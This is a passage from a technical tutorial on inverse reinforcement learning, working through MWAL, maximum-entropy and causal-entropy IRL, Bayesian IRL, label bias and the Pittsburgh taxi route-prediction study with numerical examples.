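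In the hospital robot example, the policies are P = (1, 0) for east, Q = (0, 1) for west and O = (0, 0) for the dock. Suppose the expert is now a poor one at (0.3, 0.3). Feature matching reproduces these values with 30% P, 30% Q and 40% O. In the game, any time spent in the dock could go to deliveries, so the apprentice drops O and splits its time equally between P and Q. This gives (0.5, 0.5), which beats the expert by 0.2 on both features, so v* = 0.2. For any weights the adversary might choose, the apprentice's policy is worth 0.5 and the expert's 0.3. The equal split protects against the worst-case weights, but it may not be the best policy for the true ones. If only the east wing matters, P alone would be worth 1.

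The apprentice can beat the expert here only because the designer knows the signs of the reward weights. A designer who doesn't know them has to list each feature twice, once as it is and once negated. The policy (0.5, 0.5) then scores 0.2 below the expert on both negated features. Any policy with feature values other than (0.3, 0.3) does worse than the expert on at least one feature, so v* falls to 0 and the apprentice goes back to matching the expert.

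If a sign is wrong, the guarantee fails. Going from (0.3, 0.3) to (0.5, 0.5) changes the value by 0.2(w₁ + w₂), which is a loss whenever the two true weights add up to less than zero. For example, if deliveries to the west wing do harm and the true weights are 0.25 and −0.75, the expert's policy is worth −0.15 and the apprentice's −0.25. An omitted feature can have the same effect. If the demonstrator stayed in the dock to avoid noise, which no feature records, the apprentice will make more deliveries than she did, as if she had stayed there out of laziness.

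### Multiplicative weights

The game has one column for every deterministic policy, far too many to write down. Syed and Schapire therefore adapted an algorithm by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire for very large games, and called the result MWAL (multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning):

1. Give all k features equal weight.
2. Find the best policy for the reward w·φ(s), and compute its feature expectations μ.
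3. For each feature i, rescale the policy's gain over the expert to lie between 0 and 1: gᵢ = ((1 − γ)(μᵢ − μ_E,ᵢ) + 2)/4.
4. Multiply the feature's weight by β to the power gᵢ, where β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k/T)), and rescale the weights to add up to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for T rounds in all, and return a mixed policy with an equal share for each round's policy.

Because β is below 1, each round shifts weight from features where the latest policy did well to those where it did badly. In the hospital example, the first round is a tie, which we break in favour of P. P gains 0.7 on the east wing and loses 0.3 on the west, so weight moves to the west wing and Q is best in round two. Q's gains exactly undo that shift, so P is chosen again in round three, and after any even number of rounds the mixture is half P and half Q. The dock never enters the mixture because no non-negative weights make it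 the best policy.

With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the result satisfies

V(apprentice) ≥ V(expert) + v* − ε,

provided that T ≥ 9 ln k / (2(ε′(1 − γ))²) and the number of demonstrations is at least 2/(ε′(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ). Here ε′ is a third of what is left of ε after subtracting the errors from planning, estimation, short recordings and imperfect features.

In every round, the best policy for the current weights gains at least v* under those weights, since v* is the least that a best reply can gain. The multiplicative update ensures that, over the T rounds, the adversary's weights keep the gain nearly as low as any fixed weights chosen in hindsight. The shortfall per round is of order √(ln k/T) times the scale of the payoffs. The true weights are one such fixed choice, so under them the average policy gains at least v* minus that shortfall.

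So the number of rounds grows with log k, rather than k log k as in the projection algorithm. With 64 features, log k is about 4 and k log k is about 266. Listing every feature twice because its sign is unknown adds only about 0.7 to log k.

Each round still takes a lot of computation because the learner has to solve a complete planning problem. *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (Shani, Zahavy and Mannor, 2021) avoids this by making one small update to the learner's policy and another to the adversary's costs after each trial run. The learner's total shortfall against the expert over K runs grows with √K, plus a term for the limited number of demonstrations.

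### Driving with bad teachers

Syed and Schapire tested the method by simulating a car on a three-lane motorway, with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. They used two experts. One drove as fast as possible and did not care about collisions, while the other drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second |
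|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection, from fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| MWAL, from fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection, from bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| MWAL, from bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| MWAL, no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The last row comes from a version that needs no demonstrations. It sets μ_E to zero and looks for the policy with the best worst-case value. With the bad expert, MWAL ended up at the same speed and with the same clean record as with no expert, so her demonstrations seem to have contributed nothing. In the hospital example, demonstrations matter when the expert favours one wing, since the apprentice takes the balance between the features from her. An expert at (0.3, 0.3) leads to the same answer as no expert, (0.5, 0.5). An expert at (0.6, 0.2) leads to (0.7, 0.3), because the apprentice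 has to beat her on both wings and she favours the east.

The result for the fast expert is more puzzling. No policy can drive faster than she does, so v* is 0. The theorem therefore guarantees only that MWAL will do no worse than her, yet it halved the collisions.

A linear program makes this extra gain easier to see. Syed and colleagues solve the game with a single program whose variables, x(s, a), are the discounted number of times a policy takes action a in state s. The constraints require the visits to each state to equal its starting probability plus discounted arrivals. The program maximises B, the policy's smallest gain over the expert on any feature. The solution gives a single policy through the same rule they use to convert mixtures. On a 48 by 48 grid with 2,304 features, this took 11 seconds, compared with 1,402 seconds for MWAL with a standard planner.

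The linear program has the same theoretical guarantee as MWAL but did worse with imperfect experts. In a driving test, each of three experts was the best possible on one feature and mediocre on the other two. The expert who avoided collisions scored 6.32 on average over 10,000 random choices of true weights, while the linear program's policy scored 7.26 and MWAL's scored 8.76. The order was the same for the other two experts. Syed and colleagues describe this as a failure to break ties well. Since each expert was unbeatable on one feature, v* was again 0, and the linear program could stop at any policy that did no worse than the expert. MWAL averages policies that are each optimal for some weights, which seems to help in practice, but Syed and colleagues had no theorem to explain why.

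### Copying by classification

MWAL and the linear program both need features and a way to plan. Many engineers skip both and train a classifier to predict the demonstrator's action in each state. In 2010, Syed and Schapire, in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, worked out how much this costs. Suppose a task lasts H steps, each with a reward between 0 and R_max, and the classifier disagrees with the expert at most a fraction ε of the time in the states that she visits. For any expert,

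V(apprentice) ≥ V(expert) − 2√ε H² R_max.

If the expert falls short of the optimal policy by Δ, then also

V(apprentice) ≥ V(expert) − 4εH³ R_max − Δ.

The square root comes from experts who act at random. For a threshold ε₁, the expert chooses the classifier's action with probability at least 1 − ε₁ in some states, so copying that action there loses little reward. The other states make up at most a fraction ε/ε₁ of her visits. The total loss is proportional to ε₁ + ε/ε₁, which is smallest at ε₁ = √ε.

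A good expert removes most of this loss. An optimal expert might toss a coin between two actions in every state. The classifier can predict her choice only half the time, but both actions must be optimal, so its mistakes don't reduce the reward. If a poor expert tosses a coin between a good action and a bad one, a deterministic copy could choose the bad one every time.

With H = 10, R_max = 1 and one error in 10,000 predictions, the first bound allows a loss of 2 out of a possible 10, and the second allows 0.4 if the expert is optimal. Halving the loss means cutting the error rate to a quarter under the first bound, but only to a half under the second. A near-optimal expert is therefore easier to learn from as well as better to copy. Neither bound guarantees that the learner will outperform the expert, because the classifier is not given any information about which actions are good.

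### Learning from correct answers

More recently, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2026) used the game in a single-step setting in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*. Their learner sees questions, each paired with one correct answer, and must then answer new questions. Supervised fine-tuning of language models uses data of this kind. A mathematics problem can have millions of correct solutions, but the learner needs to produce only one. Joshi and colleagues assume that the true reward, which determines which answers are correct, belongs to a known finite list R of candidate rules. They assume nothing about how the demonstrator chooses among the correct answers.

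The usual training method, maximum likelihood, picks the model that makes the demonstrated answers most probable, but that model can be the wrong one. Suppose a question has 11 acceptable answers under the true rule and 10 under a false rule. The rules share only one answer, which the demonstrator always gives. If each rule's model chooses evenly among the answers its rule accepts, the demonstrated answer has probability 1/10 under the false rule and 1/11 under the true one. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the false rule, and nine of its ten answers are wrong.

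Joshi and colleagues instead give every rule the same starting weight. The learner gives the answer with the largest total weight of rules that accept it. It then sees the demonstrator's answer, but is never told whether its own was correct. It drops every rule that rejects the demonstrator's answer, and doubles the weight of every remaining rule that rejects the learner's answer.

Even so, the learner makes at most log₂|R| mistakes if the demonstrations are always correct. Each rule starts with a weight of 1, so the total starts at |R|. After a mistake, the learner drops the rules that accept only its own answer and doubles the weight of those that accept only the expert's. The rules that accepted its answer had at least as much total weight as those that accepted the expert's, so it removes at least as much weight as it adds, and the total never rises above |R|. The true rule's weight doubles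 with every mistake, so after n mistakes it is 2ⁿ, which cannot exceed the total. For a million rules, the limit is 19 mistakes.

As in MWAL, Joshi and colleagues' method shifts weight to the rewards under which the learner's latest choice looks worst. They learned of Syed and Schapire's 2007 paper while preparing their own, and they show that it already covers this setting if each candidate rule counts as a feature. They improve the bound on the number of examples, which grows with 1/ε for an optimal demonstrator and 1/ε² in general. Syed and Schapire's analysis gives 1/ε² in both cases. For a million rules, an error ε of 0.1 and a 5% risk of failure, the new bounds give about 2,650 demonstrations from an optimal demonstrator and more than 300,000 from an arbitrary one. The method is not yet practical for language models because it stores a weight for every rule, and the number of rules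 grows exponentially with the number of parameters in the reward model.

Learning is harder when the list of rules is infinite. Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) prove in *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* that the number of demonstrations needed to reach error ε can grow like (1/ε)^ℓ, where ℓ is the largest number of correct answers to any question. With three correct answers, halving the error can take eight times as many demonstrations. If each example listed all its correct answers, about 1/ε examples would be enough.

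Sometimes no number of demonstrations is enough. In one example, all but one of the possible rules accept 1 as an answer to every question, along with either 2 or 3, depending on the question. The last rule accepts 2 and 3 but never 1. If the demonstrator never answers 1, the learner sees only 2s and 3s and cannot tell which kind of rule is true. Always answering 1 is always wrong under the last rule, and guessing between 2 and 3 on new questions can be wrong half the time under the others. The learner could find out which kind of rule is true by checking once whether 1 is correct.

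## 2008: The maximum-entropy model of demonstrations

When a demonstrator is imperfect, several mixtures of policies usually match her average feature counts, and feature matching doesn't determine which one the learner should use. Brian Ziebart, Andrew Maas, Andrew Bagnell and Anind Dey addressed this problem in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assigned a probability to every possible path, choosing the most even distribution that matches the demonstrator's average feature counts.

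Suppose a walker can cross a park by three equally long routes, which pass over 0, 1 and 2 cells of grass, and she averages 0.5 cells per walk. Probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0) for the three routes match this average, and so do (0.75, 0, 0.25) and any mixture of the two. The first set implies that she never takes the two-cell route and the second that she never takes the one-cell route, but her average is not enough to support either conclusion.

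In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) imagine a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate highway and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both numbers yet behave strangely, driving in circles for 136 miles on one trip and avoiding highways and bridges on all the others.

### From entropy to an exponential

The entropy of a distribution over paths is

H = −Σ P(ξ) ln P(ξ).

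Entropy is 0 when one path is certain and largest when all paths are equally likely. For three paths, the maximum is ln 3 ≈ 1.10. The two distributions above have entropies of 0.69 and 0.56. Ziebart and colleagues take the principle of maximum entropy from a 1957 paper by the physicist Edwin Jaynes. The principle is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the data, since any other choice adds a preference that the data do not support.

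Write f(ξ) for the feature counts of path ξ and μ_E for the demonstrator's average counts, without discounting. The problem is to maximise H subject to two constraints: Σ P(ξ)f(ξ) = μ_E, and the probabilities add up to 1. The method of Lagrange multipliers attaches a number to each constraint and adds the constraints to the objective. With a list w for the features and a single number λ for the total probability, this gives

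−Σ P(ξ) ln P(ξ) + w·(Σ P(ξ)f(ξ) − μ_E) + λ(Σ P(ξ) − 1).

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to the probability of each path is zero:

−ln P(ξ) − 1 + w·f(ξ) + λ = 0.

Solving for P(ξ) gives exp(w·f(ξ)) times exp(λ − 1). The second factor is the same for every path, so its only job is to make the probabilities add up to 1. The result is

P(ξ) = exp(w·f(ξ)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ exp(w·f(ξ′)) over all paths.

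The multipliers w (θ in Ziebart and colleagues' notation) were introduced only to enforce feature matching, but they now act as reward weights. The formula is the Boltzmann rule with the rationality coefficient β absorbed into the weights. Paths with equal reward have equal probability, and each extra unit of reward makes a path e ≈ 2.72 times as likely.

For the walker, let x = exp(w), where w is the weight on a cell of grass. The three routes have probabilities proportional to 1, x and x², so matching her average requires

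(x + 2x²) / (1 + x + x²) = 0.5, or 3x² + x − 1 = 0.

The positive solution is x ≈ 0.434, so w is about −0.83. The three routes then have probabilities of about 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116, and the entropy is 0.90. A route with one more cell of grass than another is about 0.434 times as likely.

Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention a second justification, which resembles Syed and Schapire's game. An adversary chooses the true distribution from all those that match the data, and the learner incurs the log loss, −ln of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The maximum-entropy distribution minimises the worst-case expected loss. In the park, its expected loss is 0.90 whichever matching distribution is true, because ln P depends only on the route's grass count. A learner who predicts (0.5, 0.5, 0) has an expected loss of 0.69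 if that prediction is right, but an infinite loss the first time the walker crosses two grass cells.

### Fitting the weights

With many features, no simple equation gives w. The standard approach is maximum likelihood, which here means maximising the average log-probability of the demonstrated paths:

L(w) = w·μ_E − ln Z(w).

The derivative of ln Z(w) is Σ f(ξ)exp(w·f(ξ)) / Z(w), which is the model's own average feature count. The gradient is therefore

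∇L(w) = μ_E − Σ P(ξ)f(ξ),

the demonstrated feature counts minus the expected ones. If the model predicts more grass than the walker crosses, the update lowers the weight on grass. At the top of L the gradient is zero and the counts match, so maximum likelihood and maximum entropy lead to the same weights.

Gradient ascent starts at w = 0, where the model gives the three routes equal probability and predicts 1 cell of grass per walk on average, so the gradient is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. With a step size of 1, the weight moves to −0.5, then −0.68, −0.76 and −0.80, and settles at −0.83. When each action has only one possible outcome, L has no local maxima below the global maximum, so gradient ascent reaches the best weights from any starting point.

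Because the counts match, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee still holds. An early abstract of *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* states that it holds for the expert's unknown reward, even when the demonstrations do not contain enough information to recover that reward. But matching the counts also means that a robot that samples its routes from the model will cross as much grass as the walker does. The robot can instead use the weights to find and take the route with the highest reward, which crosses no grass. If the walker's lapses are random, the robot then does better than she does by her own standards.

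Unlike in maximum margin planning, the frequency of lapses now affects the learned weights. In the earlier choice between a paved route and a lawn route with two cells of grass, the model learns a grass weight of −ln(9)/2 ≈ −1.10 from a walker who keeps to the paving on nine days in ten, and −2.30 from one who does so on 99 days in 100.

If the walker always avoids the grass, the likelihood keeps rising as the grass weight falls, so no finite weight maximises it. The usual remedy is regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Ziebart and colleagues cite a result by Miroslav Dudík and Robert Schapire that penalising the absolute size of each weight is equivalent to letting the model's average for each feature differ from the demonstrator's by up to a set amount. In the three-route example, allowing an error of 0.1 cells gives this walker a grass weight of about −2.38, which depends as much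 on the chosen allowance as on the walker's behaviour.

The fit also uses only the averages from the demonstrations. Ten walks divided six, three and one among the three routes contain five cells of grass in total, as do ten walks divided five, five and none. The weight is −0.83 in both cases, so the model gives the two-cell route a probability of 12% even for a walker who has never used it.

### Counting visits without listing routes

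Each gradient step needs the model's expected feature counts, and adding up over all paths is out of the question for most maps. Twenty successive junctions with two exits each already allow more than a million routes. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by sweeping through the map twice, backwards from the destination and then forwards from the start. For a map where actions have certain outcomes, and with the starting values from *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, which count only paths that reach the goal, the procedure is:

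1. Set Z = 1 at the goal and Z = 0 everywhere else.
2. Sweep backwards. At each state, add up exp(reward of the step) × Z(next state) over the available actions, and store the sum as the state's new Z. Repeat for a large fixed number of steps, keeping the goal at 1.
3. Give each action a probability equal to its term in that sum divided by the state's Z.
4. Put a probability of 1 on the starting state.
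5. Sweep forwards. At each time step, pass every state's probability on to its neighbours according to the action probabilities.
6. Add up each state's probabilities over time to get its expected number of visits.

Multiplying each state's visits by its features and adding up gives the expected feature counts. (The formula printed for step 5 in the original paper has two state indices the wrong way round.)

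To run this on the park, give it a layout. At the gate, the walker either takes a paved path all the way to the door or crosses one cell of grass to a bench. From the bench, she either follows the paving to the door or crosses a second cell. With exp(w) = 0.434, the backward sweep gives

Z(door) = 1,
Z(bench) = 1 + 0.434 = 1.434,
Z(gate) = 1 + 0.434 × 1.434 = 1.623.

At the gate, the paved path has probability 1/1.623 = 0.616 and the grass 0.384. At the bench, the paved path has probability 1/1.434 = 0.697 and the grass 0.303. In the forward sweep, the walker reaches the bench with probability 0.384 and crosses the second cell with probability 0.384 × 0.303 = 0.116. The expected grass count is 0.384 + 0.116 = 0.5, as required.

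Z is the total weight of all the paths to the goal, so a state with many mediocre continuations can have a higher Z than a state with a single good one. In a map with loops, Z can be infinite. If every junction has two ways on and each step has reward −c, there are 2ⁿ paths of n steps, each with weight exp(−cn). When c is below ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the number of paths grows faster than their weights shrink, so the sum diverges. Ziebart and colleagues note that Z can fail to converge even when every reward is negative, although the weights that fit demonstrations of finite length do not have this problem.

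### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

A year earlier, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had also built a probabilistic model of an imperfect expert, but they put the probabilities in a different place. They argued that behaviour rarely contains enough information to single out one reward, so the learner should keep a probability distribution over rewards. It starts from a prior, the distribution it holds before seeing any behaviour, and updates it by Bayes' theorem:

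P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(R) × Π exp(αQ*(s, a; R)) / Σ exp(αQ*(s, a′; R)).

The product is over the observed state-action pairs, and the sum is over the actions available in each state. Q*(s, a; R) is the total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. α measures confidence in the expert, as β does elsewhere. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert tries to maximise reward without exploring, and that her policy does not change over time.

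Their framework contains Ng and Russell's as a special case. If the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, and the prior favours rewards close to zero in most states, then Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the single most probable reward. Because the distribution over rewards often has several peaks, Ramachandran and Amir prefer its mean. They also prove that the best policy for the mean reward minimises the learner's expected loss under its uncertainty about the reward, because the value of any fixed policy is linear in the reward.

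The distribution has no convenient formula, so they sample from it with an algorithm called PolicyWalk. It proposes random moves between neighbouring reward functions, accepts or rejects each move according to the ratio of their probabilities, and keeps track of the current optimal policy so that it rarely has to plan from scratch. In tests on random environments with 10 to 1,000 states, the mean of the sampled rewards was closer to the true reward than Ng and Russell's estimate, and the resulting policy performed better. The demonstrators were a learner stopped shortly before it reached the optimal policy and a planner that looked slightly too few steps ahead. Neither made mistakes according to the exponential rule that the method assumes, so it evidently tolerates some error in its model of the expert.

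The equations of Ziebart and colleagues define a distribution over trajectories and then fit a single set of weights. Those in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* do the same, although its text describes maximum-entropy IRL as a search for a distribution over reward functions.

Giving only the best-fitting weights can hide a lot of uncertainty. Under the Bayesian model with α = 1, the walker's ten walks (six, three and one) contain 14 decisions, ten at the gate and four at the bench, and she chose grass in five of them. The best-fitting weight is ln(5/9) ≈ −0.59, but weights of −0.1 and −1.2 each make her decisions more than half as probable as the best weight does. A Bayesian learner keeps a probability distribution over all the possible weights. Inverse reward design later combined such a distribution over rewards with a maximum-entropy model of behaviour.

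Bayesian IRL requires a lot of computation. In 2022, Gleave and Toyer wrote that it had worked only in relatively simple environments, such as small ones with discrete states. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has since made each sampling step take much less computation than in PolicyWalk and extended this kind of sampling to continuous spaces.

### Label bias

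The same ten walks give a weight of −0.83 under the maximum-entropy model and −0.59 under the Bayesian one, because the two models make different assumptions about how the walker makes mistakes. In Ramachandran and Amir's model, the walker makes a separate, noisy decision at every junction, comparing actions by the best route that follows each. The maximum-entropy model instead assigns probabilities to whole routes.

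Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good roads from A to B. Path 3 separates from the others at the first junction, while paths 1 and 2 share a stretch of road and split later. The maximum-entropy model gives each path a probability of one third. In the junction-by-junction model, half the drivers take path 3 at the first junction and the rest split equally at the second, so paths 1 and 2 get 25% each. This model also gives a different split for the return trip from B to A.

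This effect is called label bias, a term from work on conditional random fields, which are models for labelling sequences such as the words of a sentence. In the junction-by-junction model, a path loses probability at every fork, so the best path may not be the most probable one. Suppose that path 1 has a reward of 0, and paths 2 and 3 each have −0.1. The junction-by-junction model gives path 1 a probability of 0.525 × 0.525 ≈ 28% and path 3, which has a lower reward, a probability of 47.5%. The maximum-entropy model gives path 1 about 36% and each of the others about 32%.

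The models also differ in practice. *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, mainly criticises the junction-by-junction model because finding its best weights is a non-convex problem, so an optimiser can get stuck at a local peak, and because the result carries no performance guarantee.

It is less clear that people choose among whole routes, as the maximum-entropy model assumes. The model predicts that two thirds of drivers will head towards paths 1 and 2 at the first junction, because that road forks later. If the fork is trivial, such as which side of a traffic island to pass, a 50/25/25 split seems closer to what drivers would do. Bobu and colleagues' experiment with near-copies of one route suggests the same. Label bias is a real defect in a model meant to rank paths by reward, but treating every path as a separate option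 creates a bias towards places with many paths.

### Twenty-five taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested their model on what was, to their knowledge, the largest set of demonstrations used for IRL until then. They gave GPS recorders to 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, whose experience ranged from one month to 40 years. Over 12 weeks, the devices recorded more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. The researchers fitted the readings to a map of more than 300,000 road segments, with 900,000 possible transitions between them. They then split the traces into about 13,000 trips wherever a taxi had stopped for long enough, and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too noisy or too circular. They trained the model on a fifth of the rest, about 1,850 trips, and kept 7,403 for testing.

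Each path had 22 features: miles of road by type, speed and number of lanes, and counts of turns by kind, from straight on to hard left. All the drivers shared one set of weights, whatever their destination. The model included only a fixed class of reasonably good paths, to save computing time and limit driving in circles.

Each method predicted the route of each test trip from its start and end points. The methods in the two "junction by junction" rows use the same kind of choice model as Ramachandran and Amir. One predicts the most probable path under that model, and the other predicts the path with the highest total reward under the model's learned weights.

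| Method | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by estimated time | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Junction by junction, most probable path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Junction by junction, cheapest path | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The maximum-entropy model did significantly better than every other method on each measure. It beat maximum margin planning by 3.5 percentage points of distance. The junction-by-junction model, which also allows for imperfect drivers, beat maximum margin planning by about 2.4 points, so most of the gain seems to come from allowing for mistakes and a smaller part from assigning probabilities to whole routes. The advantage over junction-by-junction modelling is clearer in the last column. If the logarithms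 are natural, the maximum-entropy model gave the drivers' actual routes nearly three times as much probability, in geometric mean.

Nearly half the trips still differed from the prediction by more than a tenth of their length. The test measures only how well the model predicts drivers. Nobody knew the drivers' true rewards, so the table cannot show whether the learned weights were right.

A model that assigns a probability to every path can also predict where a driver is going. By Bayes' theorem, a destination becomes more likely if the route so far is an efficient way to reach it. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, the model's predictions were off by an average of 6.7 km after 10% of a trip and 3.3 km after 90%. Predestination, a system designed for this task, had errors of 7.7 and 3.7 km at best at those points, though it was slightly more accurate around the middle of the trip.

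### What the model counts as a mistake

The maximum-entropy model gives every path some probability, so a single bad detour cannot rule out a set of reward weights, as it could if the method required every demonstration to be optimal. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the model instead of margin-based, Bayesian and adversarial methods because it handles suboptimal experts and randomness in the environment.

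The Boltzmann rule requires mistakes to be random, and to be rarer the more reward they lose. Any single route with a reward 5 lower than the best route's is about 150 times less likely to be chosen. But a million routes that are each worse by 10 are together about 45 times as likely as the best one, so the model can predict that a person will nearly always choose badly because there are so many ways to do so. Restricting the taxi model to reasonably good paths limits this problem, but requires deciding in advance which paths are reasonable.

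Much of what the model treats as random has a cause. Ziebart and colleagues note that the person may know something the observer does not, or may choose partly at random. Before building the taxi model, they showed 21 students a familiar trip across the city with seven possible routes. No more than eight students preferred the same route in any situation, and only six kept to one route regardless of time of day and weather. If half the walkers in the park always keep to the paving and the other half always cross one cell of grass, they cross 0.5 cells on average, and the learned weight of −0.83 describes a careless walker, which fits neither group.

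With better features, the model can explain some of this apparent noise as preference. If a walker avoids grass only when it is wet, a separate feature for wet grass will capture that. For the taxis, the researchers added features for road conditions such as accidents and closures, and extra copies of the road features for different times of day. The share of turns predicted correctly, given the destination, rose from 91.0% to 93.2%. On whole routes, the model with these features matched 82.6% of the distance. But it also trained on four fifths of the trips instead of one fifth and had a feature for every road segment, so the extra context explains only part of that improvement.

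Adding features for weather or traffic won't help if the demonstrator is consistently wrong about something, like the walker who has never heard of the paved route. Later work on the limits of reward inference examines such systematic errors. A separate problem is that maximising the entropy of whole paths favours risky actions when outcomes are uncertain, so Ziebart maximised causal entropy instead.

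## From 2010: Chance, neural rewards and large road networks

The maximum-entropy model of 2008 suited taxi routes because a driver who turns left ends up on the road to the left. When actions have random outcomes, a person chooses the action but not the path that follows. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* handles this case with an approximation, in which the probability of a path ξ is proportional to

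exp(w·f(ξ)) × the product of the transition probabilities along ξ.

The exact distribution needs a separate normaliser Z for every possible combination of outcomes. The approximation assumes that Z is the same for all of them and that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour.

### Mistaking luck for choice

In an invented example, a walker can either keep to a paved path, for a reward of 0, or try a short cut through a gate that is open half the time. The reward is 2 if the gate is open, because she saves time, and −4 if it is locked, because she has to turn back. Trying the gate is therefore worth −1 on average.

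For each action, the approximate model multiplies each outcome's probability by exp(reward) and adds up the results. The paved path gets exp(0) = 1 and the gate gets 0.5e² + 0.5e⁻⁴ ≈ 3.70, so the model predicts that she will try the gate 79% of the time. Lowering the reward for a locked gate hardly changes the prediction, because that term is already close to zero. Even with a reward of −1,000, the prediction is 79%.

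Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, describe the flaw as letting an agent ignore the randomness in exchange for a penalty equal to the logarithm of an outcome's probability. Here the penalty is ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, which leaves the open gate with a value of 1.31, still higher than the paved path's.

The error carries over to the learned weights. Suppose the walker tries the gate only 27% of the time. The approximate model can match this only if the reward for an open gate is −0.31 or lower, which implies that she would rather walk the long way round than go through an open gate. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) lists the treatment of randomness among the main theoretical drawbacks of maximum-entropy IRL.

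### Maximum causal entropy

The remedy is to count only the randomness in the person's actions. Causal entropy is

H = E[ −Σ ln π(aₜ|sₜ) ],

where each action depends only on what she has seen so far. The entropy of whole paths also includes the unpredictability of the outcomes. As before, the model must match the demonstrator's feature expectations, and the Lagrange multipliers again act as reward weights. The solution is a "soft" version of the Bellman equations, the standard recursion for computing values in a Markov decision process. Without discounting, it is

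Q(s, a) = w·φ(s) + Σ P(s′|s, a)V(s′)

V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a))

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

Q is the value of taking an action in a state, and V is the value of the state. In the ordinary equations, V is the largest Q. The soft V is a little higher, especially when several actions are nearly as good as the best. The backward sweep uses these soft equations, and the rest of the fitting works as before.

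The 2008 approximation differs only in having ln Σ P(s′|s, a)exp(V(s′)) in place of the average Σ P(s′|s, a)V(s′). This term is larger than the average whenever the possible next states differ in value, and equal to it otherwise, so the older model overrates risky actions. The two terms are equal when every action has only one possible outcome, so the taxi results are unaffected.

Q is −1 for the gate and 0 for the paved path, so the walker tries the gate with probability e⁻¹/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 27%. An observer who sees this frequency learns only that the gate's two outcomes average −1, so rewards of 2 and −4 fit as well as 0 and −2. Watching her at a second gate that is open more often would distinguish between these pairs.

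Ziebart and colleagues proved that their distribution minimises worst-case log loss when the predictor receives outcomes only as they occur, a guarantee the older model lacks. They compared the two models on a simulated chase between three agents on a 4 by 4 grid, where an attempted move could fail up to 80% of the time. The causal model consistently predicted the agents' actions better across six settings.

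They also generated five poor demonstrations of a helicopter hovering by adding noise to an optimal controller. Maximum margin planning did badly because no cost function made these flights optimal. Measured by the original cost function, the best controller for the causal model's learned costs did at least as well as the demonstrations, and often better. However, the demonstrator's errors were random, as the model assumes.

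### Rewards from a neural network

A weighted sum can capture a dislike of wet grass only if the designer thinks to add a feature for it. With one weight for grass and another for wet ground, the reward for wet grass is the sum of the two. If dry grass and wet paving both have a reward of 0, wet grass does too.

*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) replaces w·φ(s) with a neural network R_θ(s), where θ stands for the network's parameters. The gradient becomes

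∇L(θ) = Σ over states of (demonstrated visits − expected visits) × ∇R_θ(s).

The backward and forward sweeps supply the expected visits, and backpropagation supplies ∇R_θ(s). For a linear reward, ∇R_θ(s) is φ(s), and the formula reduces to feature matching. If the states form a regular grid, the network can also learn its own spatial features from the map. The method performed about as well as the best existing ones on a public benchmark, and better on a new one whose reward depended on complex interactions between features.

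Gleave and Toyer point out that the original maximum-entropy justification no longer holds when the reward is non-linear, though the method seems to work well in practice. If the network's last layer is linear, the model still matches the demonstrated counts of the features in the layer before it, at any weights where training settles. But Abbeel and Ng's guarantee requires the true reward to be a weighted sum of the matched features, which may not hold for features the network learned. The optimisation is also no longer convex, so training can settle on a poor solution.

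A neural network has many parameters to fit, which is a drawback when demonstrations are few. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* bases the reward on the distance between a state's features and a learned point in a curved space. With 18 training paths from visitors to a ceramics gallery, this 15-parameter reward predicted new paths better than a network with 1,601 parameters, but the test used only four new paths.

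### Guided cost learning

The backward sweep needs a list of states and a model of how actions change them. A robot arm with continuously varying joint angles has no such list. Guided cost learning, which Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel published in 2016, estimates the necessary sums from sample paths. It relies on importance sampling, which corrects for the way the samples arose:

Z = Σ exp(R(ξ)) = average of exp(R(ξ))/q(ξ) over samples from q.

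Here q can be any distribution that gives every path nonzero probability. To estimate the expected part of the gradient, the algorithm takes a weighted average over the sample paths, with weight exp(R(ξ))/q(ξ) for each path ξ.

A poor choice of q makes the estimate unreliable. In the park example with three routes, the correct grass weight is −0.83. If q produces the paved route only 1% of the time, a batch of 20 samples misses it 82% of the time. The estimate from the other two routes is about 1.3 cells of grass per walk instead of 0.5, so the update lowers the grass weight even though it was already correct.

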